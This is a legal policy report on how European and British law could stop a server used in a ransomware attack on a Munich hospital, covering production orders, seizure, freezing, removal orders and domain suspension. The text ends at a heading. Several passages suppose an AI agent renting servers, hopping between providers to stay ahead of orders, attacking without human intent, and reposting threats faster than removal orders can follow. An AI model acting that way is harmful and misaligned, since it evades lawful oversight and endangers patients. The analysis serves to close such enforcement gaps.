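- **Hour 0.** At one o'clock on a Saturday morning, the hospital's computers begin to lock. Investigators trace the attack to the server in Prague.
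- **Hour 2.** A prosecutor sends emergency production orders for the customer's details to the hosting firm and the registrar. The prosecutor also orders the hosting firm to preserve the server's contents, because only a judge can approve an order to produce them.
- **Hour 4.** A judge approves a production order for the contents and the connection logs. The certificate goes to the hosting firm and the Czech authority at the same time.
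- **Hour 10.** The customer's details are due. The names turn out to be false, and the payments lead to a bank. The Regulation excludes financial services, so the investigators need a European Investigation Order for the bank's records.
- **Hour 12.** The contents and logs are due. The logs show that computers at three other hospitals have contacted the server, and investigators warn those hospitals.
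- **Hour 100.** The Czech authority's time to object runs out.

If the attackers left their decryption keys on the server, the data could let hospital staff start unlocking their computers on Saturday afternoon. But unless the hosting firm had chosen to cut off its customer, the attackers could still be using the server against other hospitals at hour 100. The logs would not show those later attacks, because the order covers only data that existed when it arrived. Investigators would need a new order for each update.

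The investigators would also need a new order each time the program moved to another provider. Ordinary malware can move this way, and so could an AI agent able to rent its own servers. If the program moved every six hours and each provider took the full eight hours to answer, the investigators would always receive a server's records after the program had left it.

If the firm in Prague ignored the orders, the eight-hour deadline for the server's contents would pass at one o'clock on Saturday afternoon. Munich could then ask the Czech authority to enforce the order, but even in an emergency that authority has five working days to recognise it. The decision might not come until the following Friday, and the firm would then get a new deadline. If the firm were tiny and had nobody on duty at night, the preamble would favour leniency, provided the firm sent the data without undue delay.

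If the hosting firm were instead in a member state without the necessary law, it could not have named an addressee, and the Munich authorities could not send it a production order. They could ask the firm to help voluntarily or use the slower European Investigation Order.

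## Seizing a server in another country, as evidence or as property

The Munich prosecutor could have the attackers' records by Saturday lunchtime while the server in Prague kept running. Czech police could stop it by seizing the machine from the data centre. Germany can ask them to seize it as evidence, because the disc may show who attacked the hospital. It can also ask them to seize it as property used to commit a crime, which a court may later confiscate.

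Either way, the German order goes to a Czech authority, and Czech officers deal with the hosting firm. But neither kind of request is meant to stop the attack, and the server could still be running in both cases. Investigators who want evidence need only a reliable copy of the disc. Those who want to confiscate the server need to make sure that nobody sells, hides or destroys it in the meantime.

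### What police can seize under the Budapest Convention

The Budapest Convention dates from 2001 and had 82 parties by May 2026, according to CADE's *Papua New Guinea joins Budapest Convention on cybercrime* (2026). Its text and official explanatory report appear together in the Council of Europe's *Convention on Cybercrime* (2025). Article 19 requires each party to let its own authorities search computers in its territory and "seize or similarly secure" the data they find. They must be able to do four things:

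- take away a computer, part of one, or a storage medium;
- make and keep a copy of the data;
- keep the stored data intact;
- remove the data from the computer, or make them inaccessible there.

The last of these is the closest the convention comes to a power to stop a harmful program. The convention defines computer data to include programs, so the definition covers the malware on the Prague server and would cover the software of an AI agent installed there. According to the explanatory report, police can make data inaccessible by encrypting them or otherwise denying everyone access. The report recommends this for dangerous material, such as viruses and instructions for making bombs. The data still exist, and the suspect may get them back after the case ends.

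The explanatory report says investigators sometimes have to take the whole machine, for example when an unusual operating system makes copying impossible or when they want to recover overwritten files. It also explains that Article 19 requires a power to make system administrators help with a search, partly because investigators without that help might block access to a computer for a long time, harming innocent businesses and their customers.

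The Cybercrime Convention Committee's *Assessing Article 19 Budapest Convention on the search and seizure* (2024) explains why countries may need new legislation to seize data. Police cannot carry data away as they would a box of papers, and a law about seizing "things" may not cover data. The committee, which represents the parties to the convention, received replies from 74 of the 75 countries it asked about their laws. In a follow-up form, the Council of Europe still reminds parties to ensure they have the power to remove data or make them inaccessible.

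### Asking another country to search and seize

Article 19 gives German police no power over a server in Prague. To obtain data from it, Germany has to use Article 31, which lets one party ask another to search a computer in the other's territory, seize or similarly secure the data, and disclose them. This is a form of mutual legal assistance, and the request passes through the stages described earlier.

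It is unclear whether Germany could use Article 31 only to have the program stopped. The explanatory report supports this use, because it says "similarly secure" covers making data inaccessible as well as copying them. But Article 31 also mentions disclosure, which suggests that the requesting country is supposed to want the data. The convention's general duty to cooperate likewise concerns investigations, court proceedings and the collection of evidence. A careful prosecutor would therefore ask for the server's contents and add a request to lock the program once Czech police had copied it.

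The convention calls for a faster response when the data are particularly vulnerable to loss or modification, but sets no deadline. Danger to the hospital's patients is not in itself a reason for speed under Article 31. Each party must also have a contact point available day and night. Its listed tasks are giving technical advice and legal information, preserving data, collecting evidence and locating suspects, and do not include stopping an attack.

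The Czech authorities would apply their own law and any other treaty they had with Germany. If no such treaty existed, they could refuse a request that concerned a political offence or threatened Czech sovereignty, security or other essential interests. They could also postpone action that would harm a Czech investigation, for example if Czech police were already watching the server in the hope of catching its owner and wanted to leave it on.

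An attack by an AI agent could raise a further difficulty, because the convention requires countries to criminalise attacks on computers only when someone commits them intentionally. If an agent broke into the hospital's network without anyone intending it to, there might be no crime of this kind. Investigators could probably still start a case, because they would not know at first whether a person was behind the attack, and the convention's search powers extend to other crimes committed with a computer. But the request would become harder to justify if they found that nobody had committed a crime.

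### A request for logs that took websites offline

A request for evidence can shut down a service even when nobody has asked for that, as happened in October 2004. An Italian prosecutor wanted records from Indymedia, a network of activist news sites, and Italy sent a request to the United States under the two countries' mutual legal assistance treaty. Rackspace, the company hosting the sites, was based in Texas, but the servers were in London. Rackspace received an American subpoena and handed over the drives. About 20 Indymedia sites, most of them European, went offline, along with some unrelated sites.

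In 2005 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American civil liberties group, persuaded a court to unseal the papers, which showed that the subpoena had asked only for log files. A copy of the logs would have satisfied it. The drives came back within a week, but until then publishers in several countries were offline because of a request about a few web pages.

The British government told Parliament that no British law enforcement agency had been involved, even though the machines were in London. The United States' power over the company was enough to obtain them.

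The case is still a poor model for stopping an attack. The sites went down because a company handed over more than it had to, and a better-organised company would have sent the logs and left the sites running. Seizing a machine that many customers share would also cut off all of them. On a large cloud service, seizing one machine might not stop the program, because the provider may be able to restart a customer's software on another machine when one fails.

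### Two newer treaties, neither in force

Neither of the two main treaties meant to improve on this system had taken effect by early December 2026. One is a second protocol to the Budapest Convention, adopted by the Council of Europe in 2021. It needs five ratifications to take effect, according to the Council of Europe's *Japan becomes 2nd state to ratify the Second Additional Protocol* (2023). In April 2026, Costa Rica became the fourth of its 52 signatories to ratify it, according to the Council of Europe's *Second Additional Protocol to the Cybercrime Convention*.

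The protocol would let investigators go directly to companies in other countries for information, but it would not require those companies to suspend anything. Investigators could ask a domain registrar who had registered a name, or ask a service provider to identify a subscriber. Even traffic data would have to come through the provider's government.

The protocol's provision for emergency mutual assistance might also speed up the seizure of a server. It applies when there is a significant and imminent risk to someone's life or safety, which would include a risk to patients in intensive care. The request would go from one government to another, and the protocol sets no fixed deadline for carrying it out.

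The United Nations Convention against Cybercrime is further from taking effect. Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, counted 96 signatories and three of the 40 ratifications it needs on 4 December. Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and two-thirds of the EU's members have signed, but the United States has not.

The UN convention largely repeats the Budapest Convention's provisions on search and seizure, including the power to make data inaccessible, and its provision for asking another country to search and seize. It also lets a party ask another to freeze and confiscate equipment used to commit one of the convention's offences. The convention would therefore cover taking a server both as evidence and as property, and it could have far more members than the EU.

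However, the UN convention gives countries no direct way to make a foreign provider shut anything down. Under its rule on production orders, which is like the one in the Budapest Convention, a country can make demands of a provider based abroad that offers services in its territory, but only for subscriber information.

Governments are discussing additions to the UN Cybercrime Convention and will meet in January 2027 to consider negotiating a protocol. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) describes a Chinese proposal that might make companies liable for providing technical support, advertising or payment services if they knew or should have known that criminals were using those services. A hosting firm facing that liability might cut off suspicious customers more readily. Russia wants many new offences, including some involving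 extremism and the criminal use of AI, and wider powers for electronic surveillance and undercover work online.

The EU and its members want any new offences to be narrow and based on evidence of a gap in the law. Britain, Norway and New Zealand have also urged restraint. Anjum and Abdalla point out that the convention is technology-neutral, so it can already apply to crimes committed with AI that meet its definitions. They think governments should see how the convention works before extending it. None of the proposals they describe would let one country order a provider in another to stop a program.

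### The European Investigation Order

Germany and the Czech Republic already have a faster way to seize evidence than either treaty provides. With a European Investigation Order, either country can ask the other for almost any investigative measure, including searching a data centre and seizing a server. The executing state normally has 30 days to decide whether to recognise the order and another 90 days to carry it out, for the total of 120 days that the European Commission quotes.

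Article 32 of Directive 2014/41/EU, which governs these orders, lets the issuing authority ask the executing state for provisional measures to prevent the "destruction, transformation, removal, transfer or disposal" of something that may serve as evidence. The executing authority should decide within 24 hours where practicable. If the Munich prosecutor sent an order at 5 a.m. on Saturday, the Czech decision would be due by 5 a.m. on Sunday.

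If the prosecutor asked Czech police to remove the server, they might copy the disc instead, because Article 10 lets the executing authority use a different measure if it would achieve the same result less intrusively. The Czech authorities would have to inform the prosecutor first, and the prosecutor could withdraw the order or add to it. But wanting the attack to stop would be a weak argument for removing the server, because the order exists to obtain evidence.

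Police can have good investigative reasons to take or isolate the machine. A running program may delete its own logs, or its owner may connect from elsewhere and wipe the disc. But there are also reasons to leave the machine on, at least at first. Switching a computer off normally clears its working memory, which might contain the keys to the hospital's encrypted files. Police might therefore cut the server's network connection but leave the power on, which would preserve the memory and stop the attackers from using the server.

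### Freezing a server so that a court can confiscate it

To treat the server as property, the prosecutor would use the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2018/1805* (2018), under which EU countries recognise one another's freezing and confiscation orders in criminal cases. A freezing order prevents the same five things as the provisional measure just described, from destruction to disposal, but the issuing authority must intend the property to be confiscated eventually.

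The law does not bind Denmark or Ireland, which still use an older system, as eucrim's *Regulation on Freezing and Confiscation Orders* explains. A German judge could send a production order to a company in Dublin but could not use this law to freeze a server there.

A judge, court or prosecutor can issue a freezing order. Another authority, such as the police, can do so if national law allows it and one of those three approves the order. The prosecutor then sends the executing authority a standard certificate, translated into a language its country accepts. The executing authority must treat the order like a domestic one. If the offence is on a list that includes computer-related crime, extortion and sabotage, and carries a maximum sentence of at least three years in the issuing state, the executing authority cannot check whether the conduct is also a crime under its own law.

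In an urgent case, the executing authority has 48 hours to decide whether to recognise the order and another 48 to take concrete steps to carry it out. If a certificate reached Prague at 5 a.m. on Saturday, the authority would have to decide by Monday morning, and the freeze might not begin until Wednesday. If an emergency production order were sent to the hosting firm at the same moment, the firm would have to answer by 1 p.m. on Saturday.

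These deadlines apply if the property is likely to disappear or if the issuing state's investigation needs speed. The prosecutor could probably meet one of those conditions, but continuing harm to patients is not one of them. If the executing authority cannot meet a deadline, it must explain why and agree on a new schedule. eucrim notes that the law sets no legal consequences for delay.

For other orders, the executing authority must act without delay, and as quickly as it would in a similar domestic case. The European Commission's report *on the application of Regulation (EU) 2018/1805* (2026) cites Eurojust's finding that authorities took between ten days and several months on average. Eurojust attributes the variation to the lack of a fixed deadline. Member states reported no particular difficulty with the 48-hour limits, although Eurojust found that they disagreed about what counts as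 urgent.

### How often freezing orders work

Countries recognised more than 2,700 freezing orders between December 2021 and December 2024, according to the European Commission, and reported carrying out more than 1,500. They refused more than 200, or about one for every 13 recognised. These figures are incomplete because two countries never supplied data and six others supplied it for only some of the years.

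A recognised order often fails because the property has gone or there was never much of it. One member state estimated that it could not find the property, or found only a negligible amount, in about 60% of the requests it received. Seven other member states reported similar experiences. A program that kept moving between hosting firms would create the same problem.

Most refusals resulted from mistakes in the paperwork. Incomplete or incorrect certificates accounted for 31 refusals in one country, and Eurojust often had to help sort out poor translations. Of the 13 countries that gave details, none had refused a freezing order on fundamental rights grounds, and only one had refused an order because the conduct was not a crime under its law. A wrong address for the data centre could therefore delay a prosecutor more than a legal objection would.

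These figures cover all kinds of property and crime. The Commission's report is mostly about recovering criminals' profits, and its examples include bank accounts and goods that a fraudster has resold. Authorities that are used to freezing money may not have a procedure for freezing a server at the weekend.

A prosecutor can send certificates to several countries at once if the property is spread across them. The prosecutor can also ask for a particular date, and the authorities must coordinate if the prosecutor states in the certificate that this is necessary. If the program ran on servers in Prague, Vienna and Madrid, police could in principle take all three at the same moment, leaving the attackers less time to move it. If the countries could not agree on a date, each would choose its own.

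### Whether a server, an account or a domain name counts as property

The freezing Regulation covers property "of any description, whether corporeal or incorporeal". It defines an instrumentality as any property that someone used, or intended to use, "in any manner, wholly or partially", to commit a crime. A server that sent instructions to the hospital's infected computers easily fits that definition. The difficulty is that the server belongs to the hosting firm, which may have known nothing about the attack.

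The EU's Court of Justice dealt with a similar problem in the 2021 case *OM*. A driver for a Turkish transport company tried to smuggle nearly 3,000 ancient coins through Bulgaria in his employer's lorry. A Bulgarian court confiscated the part of the lorry that pulled the trailer, although the company had not known about the coins. The Court of Justice held that EU law did not allow a country to confiscate an instrumentality from an owner who had acted in good faith. The case concerned an earlier law, but the European Commission considers rulings on related laws relevant to the freezing Regulation.

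If a hosting firm is like that transport company, a German court could not confiscate its server, and the prosecutor would struggle to justify freezing the machine for later confiscation. A firm that knowingly rented servers to criminals could not rely on good faith. Confiscation therefore suits the firms that are least likely to cooperate voluntarily with police. For an innocent firm's server, seizure as evidence is safer, because police can search for evidence without intending to take the machine from its owner permanently.

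The Regulation does not allow executing authorities to refuse a freezing order simply because it would interfere with an innocent third party's rights. Eurojust found that some had refused for this reason anyway, for example by declaring the certificate incomplete. Some member states want the law to allow this refusal explicitly, which would help hosting firms resist losing their machines.

The customer's account is harder to classify than the server. It is a contract for storage and computing time, perhaps with some prepaid credit. The Regulation's reference to incorporeal property could cover the customer's rights under that contract. If the customer was the attacker, an order against the account would also avoid the problem in *OM*, because it would target the attacker's rights and let the hosting firm keep its machine.

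A domain name is also largely a contractual right to have a registrar and registry keep an entry in the master list. In *Paeffgen v. Germany* (2007), the European Court of Human Rights held that the exclusive right to use a domain name could count as a possession, partly because it had economic value. This supports treating a domain name as property that a court can freeze. The prosecutor would still have to work out where it is, since the registrar may be in Helsinki and the registry in another country. The Regulation lets a prosecutor send certificates to more than one country if freezing a single item requires action in each.

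The Court of Justice may settle some of these questions in *Latranov*, which was still pending in April 2026. By then, an advocate general had analysed what "instrumentalities" means in EU law on recovering criminal assets.

### Whether freezing means switching off

Freezing an asset usually keeps it where it is. A freezing order can stop a suspect from selling a house while the family goes on living there. The European Parliament and Council defined freezing by what nobody may do to the property, and using it is not on the list. How the authorities carry out a freeze depends on the executing state's law, so the same German order could have different effects in different countries:

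| Property | A freeze that leaves it working | A freeze that stops it |
|---|---|---|
| Physical server | Police record the machine and forbid the firm to sell or scrap it | Police disconnect it or take it away |
| Customer's account | The firm blocks any transfer or closure of the account | The firm suspends the account |
| Domain name | The registrar blocks any sale or move to another registrar | The registry removes the name from the master list |

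The milder option might even protect the attack. If a registrar only locked the domain name, infected machines could still use it to find the server. A hosting firm might also hesitate to cut off the customer, as it might under a preservation order.

The prosecutor can argue for the stronger option because a running program constantly writes to the disc and can delete itself, so the authorities may have to stop it to prevent the "transformation" or "destruction" of the server's contents. This argument is strongest if the order covers the program and its files as well as the hardware. It is weaker for a domain name, which does not deteriorate with use.

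The authorities would also need to intend to confiscate the server. The freezing certificate must either come with a confiscation certificate or give an estimated date for one. A freezing order would be the wrong instrument if the prosecutor only wanted to stop the attack for a weekend. If the prosecutor did want to confiscate the server, the executing authority could not refuse just because the machine was old and worth less than the cost of seizing and storing it. Some member states have complained about this and want to be allowed to refuse such requests.

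A firm that lost its server could challenge the Czech authorities' decision in a Czech court, but would have to go to a German court to argue that there had been no good reason for the order. The server would normally stay frozen until the Czech authorities had dealt with a confiscation order or Germany had withdrawn the freeze. A small hosting firm may be more willing to disconnect a customer voluntarily because it could lose a machine for months than because of the machine's value.

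The authorities in Munich might want to use both routes, with one order to copy the server's memory and disc as evidence and another to take the machine for confiscation. These orders need separate forms and may go to different offices. The amendments that member states have proposed to the European Commission include a procedure for linking the two requests, which would save time when police are going to the same data centre for both.

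Outside the EU, the Council of Europe (2026) has also opened a protocol on asset recovery for signature. The first signatories were the EU and eight countries, including the United Kingdom. The protocol is meant to help authorities confiscate criminals' gains, including crypto-assets. It might help them recover a ransom, but a rented server is something the attackers have used rather than gained.

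### Asking the United States to restrain property

If the server were in Ohio, Germany could ask for help under Section 2467 of Title 28 of the U.S. Code, which lets American courts enforce certain foreign confiscation judgments and freeze property while a judgment is pending. A country can use the statute if it has a suitable agreement with the United States or has joined the UN's 1988 convention against drug trafficking, as nearly every country has. The crime must be one for which American law would also allow confiscation, but it does not have to involve drugs.

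Germany would send its request to the Justice Department, which would decide whether to take the matter to court. The government's lawyers could then ask for a restraining order in one of two ways. They could submit a sworn statement about the German case, showing a reasonable basis to believe that a German court would confiscate the server. Or, if a German court had already issued a restraining order, they could ask the American court to register and enforce it, provided the Attorney General had certified the order in the interest of justice. Courts cannot review the Attorney General's decision on certification.

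This is less automatic than mutual recognition in the EU, because the American government can decline to certify a valid German order. Section 2467 also has no equivalent of the two 48-hour deadlines. But once the case is in court, nobody can object on a ground already being litigated abroad over the same property, so the hosting firm could not argue the same point in Ohio and Munich at once.

Foreign countries have been able to use the statute this early only since 2010. That year a federal appeals court ruled that American courts could restrain property only after a foreign court had issued a final confiscation judgment, by which time a suspect could have moved the money. Within months, Congress changed the law to let American courts act before or after confiscation proceedings begin abroad.

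Under the statute, the purpose of a restraining order is to preserve "the availability of property". An order forbidding the Ohio firm to sell or wipe the server would do that. But the firm could fully comply and still leave the server on, with the program still attacking the hospital.

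## European orders to remove content and close websites

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/784* (2021), known as the Terrorist Content Regulation, lets an authority in one member state order a company in another to take terrorist content offline within one hour. The purpose of such an order is to remove content, whereas a freeze or a seizure stops a server only as a side effect. Providers have eight hours to answer an emergency production order, and the maximum fine under the Terrorist Content Regulation is twice as high.

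Before the Regulation began to apply in June 2022, EU countries already had to be able to remove terrorist content from servers on their own territory. They usually did so during criminal proceedings, with a judge or prosecutor involved, according to *Regulating online terrorist content* (2026), a study by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA). The Regulation lets them order removals without a judge and across borders.

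### How a removal order works

Each member state chooses which authorities can issue removal orders. These can be courts, but FRA found that few are. Germany chose its federal criminal police. Ireland chose its national police, the Garda Síochána, and gave the media regulator the power to impose penalties, as Coimisiún na Meán's *Terrorist Content Online Regulation* explains.

The authority sends the order directly to the company's contact point. A company based outside the EU must appoint a legal representative in a member state where it offers services. The order must give the exact web address of the material and explain why it counts as terrorist content. The company has one hour from receipt to delete the material or block access to it throughout the EU, and must report when it did so. It can leave the material visible outside the EU.

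The one-hour limit has a few exceptions. An authority that has never sent the company an order must explain the procedure at least 12 hours before sending its first, except in an emergency such as an imminent threat to someone's life. The hour does not start if the order contains obvious errors or lacks necessary information, or while a technical problem outside the company's control prevents it from complying.

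If the company is based in another member state, the authority there receives a copy of the order at the same time. It has 72 hours to check whether the order seriously or manifestly breaches the Regulation or the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, and the material stays offline during the check. If the authority finds a breach, the order loses its legal effect and the company must restore the material, unless the company's own terms forbid it.

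The company can demand this check within 48 hours of receiving the order, and the authority must then decide within 72 hours. The user who posted the material has the same right, but the 48 hours start only when the company explains the removal. The issuing authority can forbid the company to tell the user anything for six weeks, and can extend the ban by another six.

Both can also go to court, but they must challenge the order itself in the courts of the state that issued it. A small firm in Prague would have to sue in Germany over a German order.

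A company that persistently misses the one-hour deadline risks a fine of up to 4% of its worldwide annual turnover. The state where the company has its main establishment or representative imposes the penalty, so the German police would depend on the Czech authorities to punish the firm in Prague. If a company outside the EU has not appointed a representative, any member state can fine it, but the fine may be hard to collect if the company has no assets in Europe.

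The company must also keep the removed material and related data, such as the user's details and login records, for six months. Investigators therefore do not have to leave the material online to preserve the evidence, though they still need a separate legal basis to obtain the stored data. This preservation rule is a useful precedent for the hospital case.

### What a removal order can reach

The European Union defined terrorist content as material that does at least one of five things:

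- incites people to commit terrorist offences, including by glorifying terrorist acts;
- asks someone to commit or contribute to such an offence;
- asks someone to take part in a terrorist group's activities;
- gives instructions for making or using weapons, or for other methods of committing terrorist offences;
- threatens to commit such an offence.

Some cyberattacks on critical infrastructure can be terrorist offences, but only if the attackers have a terrorist aim, such as seriously intimidating a population or forcing a government to do something. An order could therefore cover a public guide to attacking hospitals for an extremist cause, but not an ordinary ransomware gang's demand for money, however much harm the gang had done.

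The material must also be available to a potentially unlimited number of people. The law does not cover e-mails or private messages. It also does not cover a group chat if a person decides whom to admit, but a group that automatically admits everyone counts as public.

The law's preamble excludes most of the companies that keep a program online. It excludes registries, registrars and other domain name services, as well as network operators that only carry traffic, because they do not store users' content. The law covers file-sharing and other cloud services when they make stored information public at a user's request, but not cloud firms that only supply infrastructure to a website's operator.

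A private program on a rented server does not meet the test of public availability, even if the law otherwise covers the hosting firm. The server in Prague sends instructions to machines that the attackers have infected, not to the public.

If someone published the program's code on an open website, a removal order might cover that page, provided the authority could show that the code gave instructions for a terrorist offence. But removing the page would not stop copies of the program already running.

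A removal order identifies a web address and does not require the police to find an author, so it applies whether a person or an AI agent wrote the material. It is therefore easier to use against an AI agent than orders that depend on a criminal investigation, but it can remove only what the agent publishes.

### How authorities have used removal orders

Member states issued more than 3,400 removal orders between July 2023 and October 2026, according to the European Commission's evaluation of the law, reported in The Brussels Times' *EU enforces 3,400 orders to remove terrorist content in crackdown on extremism* (2026). That is about 85 a month across the EU. The Commission's earlier *Implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/784* (2024) counted at least 349 orders from six member states by the end of 2023, so use has grown considerably.

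Removal orders are still far less common than data requests. In 2024, EU authorities sent just eight large companies roughly 300 times as many data requests as there are removal orders in an average year. The comparison is rough because removal orders concern only one kind of crime, while data requests concern every kind.

As of April 2025, companies had taken the content down in 92% of cases. This is a high rate for a cross-border order, but it doesn't show how many of the removals happened within an hour.

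The compliance rate also depends on which companies receive the orders. FRA found that authorities send them to a limited number of companies, and that this selection does not necessarily reflect where terrorist content is. Some companies refuse to cooperate, and some based outside the EU have never appointed a representative. Some authorities do not know all the hosting companies in their own country. The compliance rate might be much lower if authorities sent more orders to small hosting firms with criminal customers.

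Authorities ask for voluntary removal much more often than they order it. They made almost 190,000 of these requests, called referrals, in the same period, or about 56 for every order. In a referral, authorities notify the company of suspected terrorist content, and the company decides whether the content breaks its own terms. Officials told FRA that referrals are often more practical and flexible than orders.

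Both can go through PERCI, a platform that Europol launched in July 2023. PERCI also helps authorities avoid removing material that another country's investigators are watching. A similar check would be useful before anyone switches off a server.

The work is spread unevenly across EU states. Irish police issued only one removal order in 2025, and the company removed the content, according to the Irish Examiner's *Gardaí issued first removal order under EU terrorist content regulation*. But other countries often send orders to the large platforms based in Ireland. FRA found that the 72-hour check has typically taken place only in states with larger hosting companies.

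FRA's research in all 27 member states found no court challenges to these orders by the end of 2024. This could be because authorities choose their targets carefully, or because users never learn about the orders or do not want to argue with a foreign police force about whether they support terrorism.

The European Commission was slow to assess the law. EDRi (2024), a network of European digital rights groups, complained that the implementation report was more than eight months late. The full evaluation was due in June 2024 but appeared in November 2026. In February 2026, the Commission had announced that it would consider revising the law in light of the results.

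### The objection to one-hour removal

Critics object that a company must remove content before any court has considered whether it is illegal. FRA points out that the Regulation gives the company no way to contest the order before complying. A company that thinks the police are wrong may still comply to avoid a penalty, and small companies without legal expertise are especially likely to do so. The European Court of Human Rights has repeatedly held that court review may not be a sufficient safeguard if it happens only afterwards and only when someone asks for it.

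France's Constitutional Council has ruled on two laws requiring companies to remove terrorist content within an hour of a demand from the authorities. It struck down the first in 2020 because the authorities alone decided what was illegal, and a company had no time to get a judge's ruling before it had to comply. In 2022, it upheld the second, which implements the EU Regulation. Under that law, authorities had to give detailed reasons, and companies and users could go to an administrative court that had to rule within 72 hours.

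The definition of terrorist content is also hard to apply. Officials told FRA that it was difficult to separate "glorification" of terrorism from radical opinions that people may lawfully express. The Regulation exempts journalism, education, art, research and controversial views in public debate, but a police officer has to decide whether an exemption applies. Authorities and companies look mainly for jihadist material and often give far-right material less scrutiny. FRA concluded that Muslims and Arabic speakers face a higher risk of having lawful posts removed.

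Supporters of the deadline can point to the 2019 attack in Christchurch, New Zealand, when a gunman livestreamed the murder of worshippers at two mosques. An ordinary court procedure would be too slow to stop a video like that from spreading, because people can copy it before a judge has reviewed the case. The EU also added safeguards to the Commission's original proposal. The cross-border check and the duty to keep removed material allow mistakes to be corrected within days. FRA found that the authorities generally try to target only content that is clearly terrorist.

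These are good arguments for acting quickly against a livestream but weaker ones for acting quickly against an old pamphlet. The Regulation sets the same deadline for both. FRA suggests letting a company challenge an order before complying if it has a properly justified concern that the material is not terrorist content. This would delay some removals but would probably make little difference in clear cases, where the company would have no grounds for a challenge.

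The bigger weakness is that the safeguards do not apply to referrals, which make up more than 98% of the combined total. In theory, a company can ignore a referral, but some of FRA's interviewees thought that companies might remove material without properly assessing it because they expected an order to follow. Governments do not have to include referrals in their annual reports on the law, so it is hard to tell how often this happens.

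### Closing a website to protect consumers

Removal orders cannot touch a domain name, but another EU law can. Regulation (EU) 2017/2394, which has applied since January 2020, sets out how national consumer protection authorities must work together and which powers they must have. Under Article 9(4)(g), an authority must be able to do the following, itself or through another body:

- remove content, restrict access to a website or app, or have it display a warning;
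- order a hosting company to remove, disable or restrict access to it;
- where appropriate, order a registry or registrar to delete a domain name and let the authority register it.

Of these measures, taking over the domain name is the most powerful in the hospital case, because the authority that controls a name decides where it leads. A consumer authority might use that control to show shoppers a warning. In a malware case, the same step could send infected machines to a harmless server instead of the attackers'.

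But the authority can use this power only if it has no other effective way to stop the infringement and is acting to avoid a risk of serious harm to consumers' collective interests. The law also covers only software that a trader operates, or has someone operate, to give consumers access to goods or services. That includes a fake online shop but not a server that sends commands to a hospital's computers.

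If a German authority wants a Finnish registrar to delete a domain name, it asks its Finnish counterpart to act, because this procedure does not provide for direct orders to foreign companies. The Finnish authority chooses the appropriate measure and may need a court's approval, depending on national law. It must act without delay and within six months, unless it gives specific reasons for taking longer. If the German authority first needs information, such as who runs an online shop, the Finnish authority normally has another 30 days to provide it.

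The Finnish authority can refuse if Finland is already taking action against the same trader over the same infringement. It can also refuse if its own investigation finds no infringement, if the German authority has not supplied the necessary information, or if the trader has promised to stop by a date that has not yet passed. These grounds are sensible in a dispute about misleading prices, but a promise to stop at a later date would not help much during an attack on a hospital.

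The best-known use of these powers took place within one country. In November 2021, French officials ordered search engines and app stores to stop listing Wish, an American shopping site, after tests found that many products sold there were dangerous. They relied on a law that France had passed to implement Article 9(4)(g). The Constitutional Council upheld that law in October 2022.

France could issue orders to search engines and app stores that did business in France, so it did not have to compel Wish's hosting company or ask another government for help. But Wish kept running, and anyone who typed in its address could still shop there. Similar orders would do little against malware, which does not use a search engine to find its server.

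Well-documented cases of one member state asking another to delete a domain name under this law are hard to find, so it is difficult to say how quickly authorities would act on such a request or how often they would refuse.

### Orders to act and orders to inform

The EU's Digital Services Act, which governs online intermediaries, covers orders to disable content in Article 9 and orders to disclose data in Article 10. Both articles apply to intermediaries of any size, including hosting firms, network operators and domain name companies. The Act's best-known rules are for the largest platforms and search engines. Peers (2026) reports in *Digital Services Act* that the European Commission added ChatGPT to this group in August 2026.

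| | Article 9: orders to act | Article 10: orders to inform |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of the order | Specific items of illegal content | Information about specific users |
| What the order must identify | The content, for example by its exact web address | The users, for example by account name |
| Limit on the order | Its territorial reach must be no wider than strictly necessary | It can require only data the provider already collects for its service and controls |
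| What the provider must do under the Act | Report whether and when it carried out the order | Confirm receipt, and report whether and when it carried out the order |

The Act defines illegal content as any information that breaks EU or national law, in itself or in relation to an activity. This category is much broader than terrorist content, and could arguably include malicious software or instructions sent to infected machines.

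But neither article gives an authority the power to issue an order. That power has to come from other EU or national law. According to the preamble, the Act also does not regulate how one country enforces its orders in another. A registrar in Helsinki could therefore satisfy Article 9 by promptly telling a German court that it had not carried out its order, though it might still have broken another law by not acting.

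The two articles are therefore less equal than they appear. A prosecutor who wants data can combine the standard format with the EU's production orders, which have fixed deadlines and a procedure for enforcement abroad. Orders to act have an equivalent only in special fields such as terrorist content. *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reported that the Commission began collecting evidence for an evaluation of the Act on 4 December 2026 and will examine how the Act interacts with other EU laws.

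### The attackers' web page and their server

Suppose the people attacking the Munich hospital also have a public web page, hosted by the same firm in Prague. On it, they claim the attack for an extremist cause and threaten to shut down more hospitals unless the government meets their demands. They also run a fake pharmacy that sells medicines to patients who can no longer reach the hospital.

| What the attackers run | Removal order | Request to a consumer authority |
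|---|---|---|
| Public page with the threat | Must be offline within an hour | Does not apply |
| Fake pharmacy | Does not apply | May lead to blocking or loss of the domain name, normally within six months |
| Program on the rented server | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Domain name used by infected machines | Does not apply | May work if the fake pharmacy uses the same name |

If the German federal police sent a removal order at 3 a.m., the page would have to be offline by 4 a.m. The threat to patients' lives could justify skipping the 12-hour notice. The Czech authority would have until 3 a.m. three days later to review the order on its own initiative.

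The firm could comply by deleting the page and leaving the program alone, even if both were on the same machine. If it had no access to the customer's files, it might have to disconnect the whole server to make the page unavailable. That would also stop the program, but only because of how the firm had set up its service. The attackers could avoid this by keeping the page and the program on different servers.

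An AI agent could also keep reposting the threat. If it used a new address every ten minutes, the police would need a separate order for each one. Even if they sent every order immediately, six copies could be online at once without any company missing its deadline.

The fake pharmacy might give the authorities grounds to act against the domain name. If the infected machines used the same name to find their server, deleting it would cut them off from their instructions, unless they had a spare name or a numerical address. Before that could happen, a German consumer authority would have to persuade its Finnish counterpart that shoppers were at risk. The malware's danger to the hospital's patients would not count, because they are not the attackers' customers.

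## British orders to suspend IP addresses and domain names

In Britain, Schedule 18 to the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which received Royal Assent on 29 April, lets a judge order a company to prevent access to an IP address or domain name that someone is using for serious crime. The danger from that crime, for example to a hospital, can itself be the reason for the order. The officers who apply do not have to be looking for evidence or planning to confiscate anything. The Home Office's impact assessment, *Crime and Policing Bill 2025* (2025), gives the aim as disrupting or stopping crime that harms people in the UK, rather than investigating it with a view to charges.

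### Why the government wanted a court order

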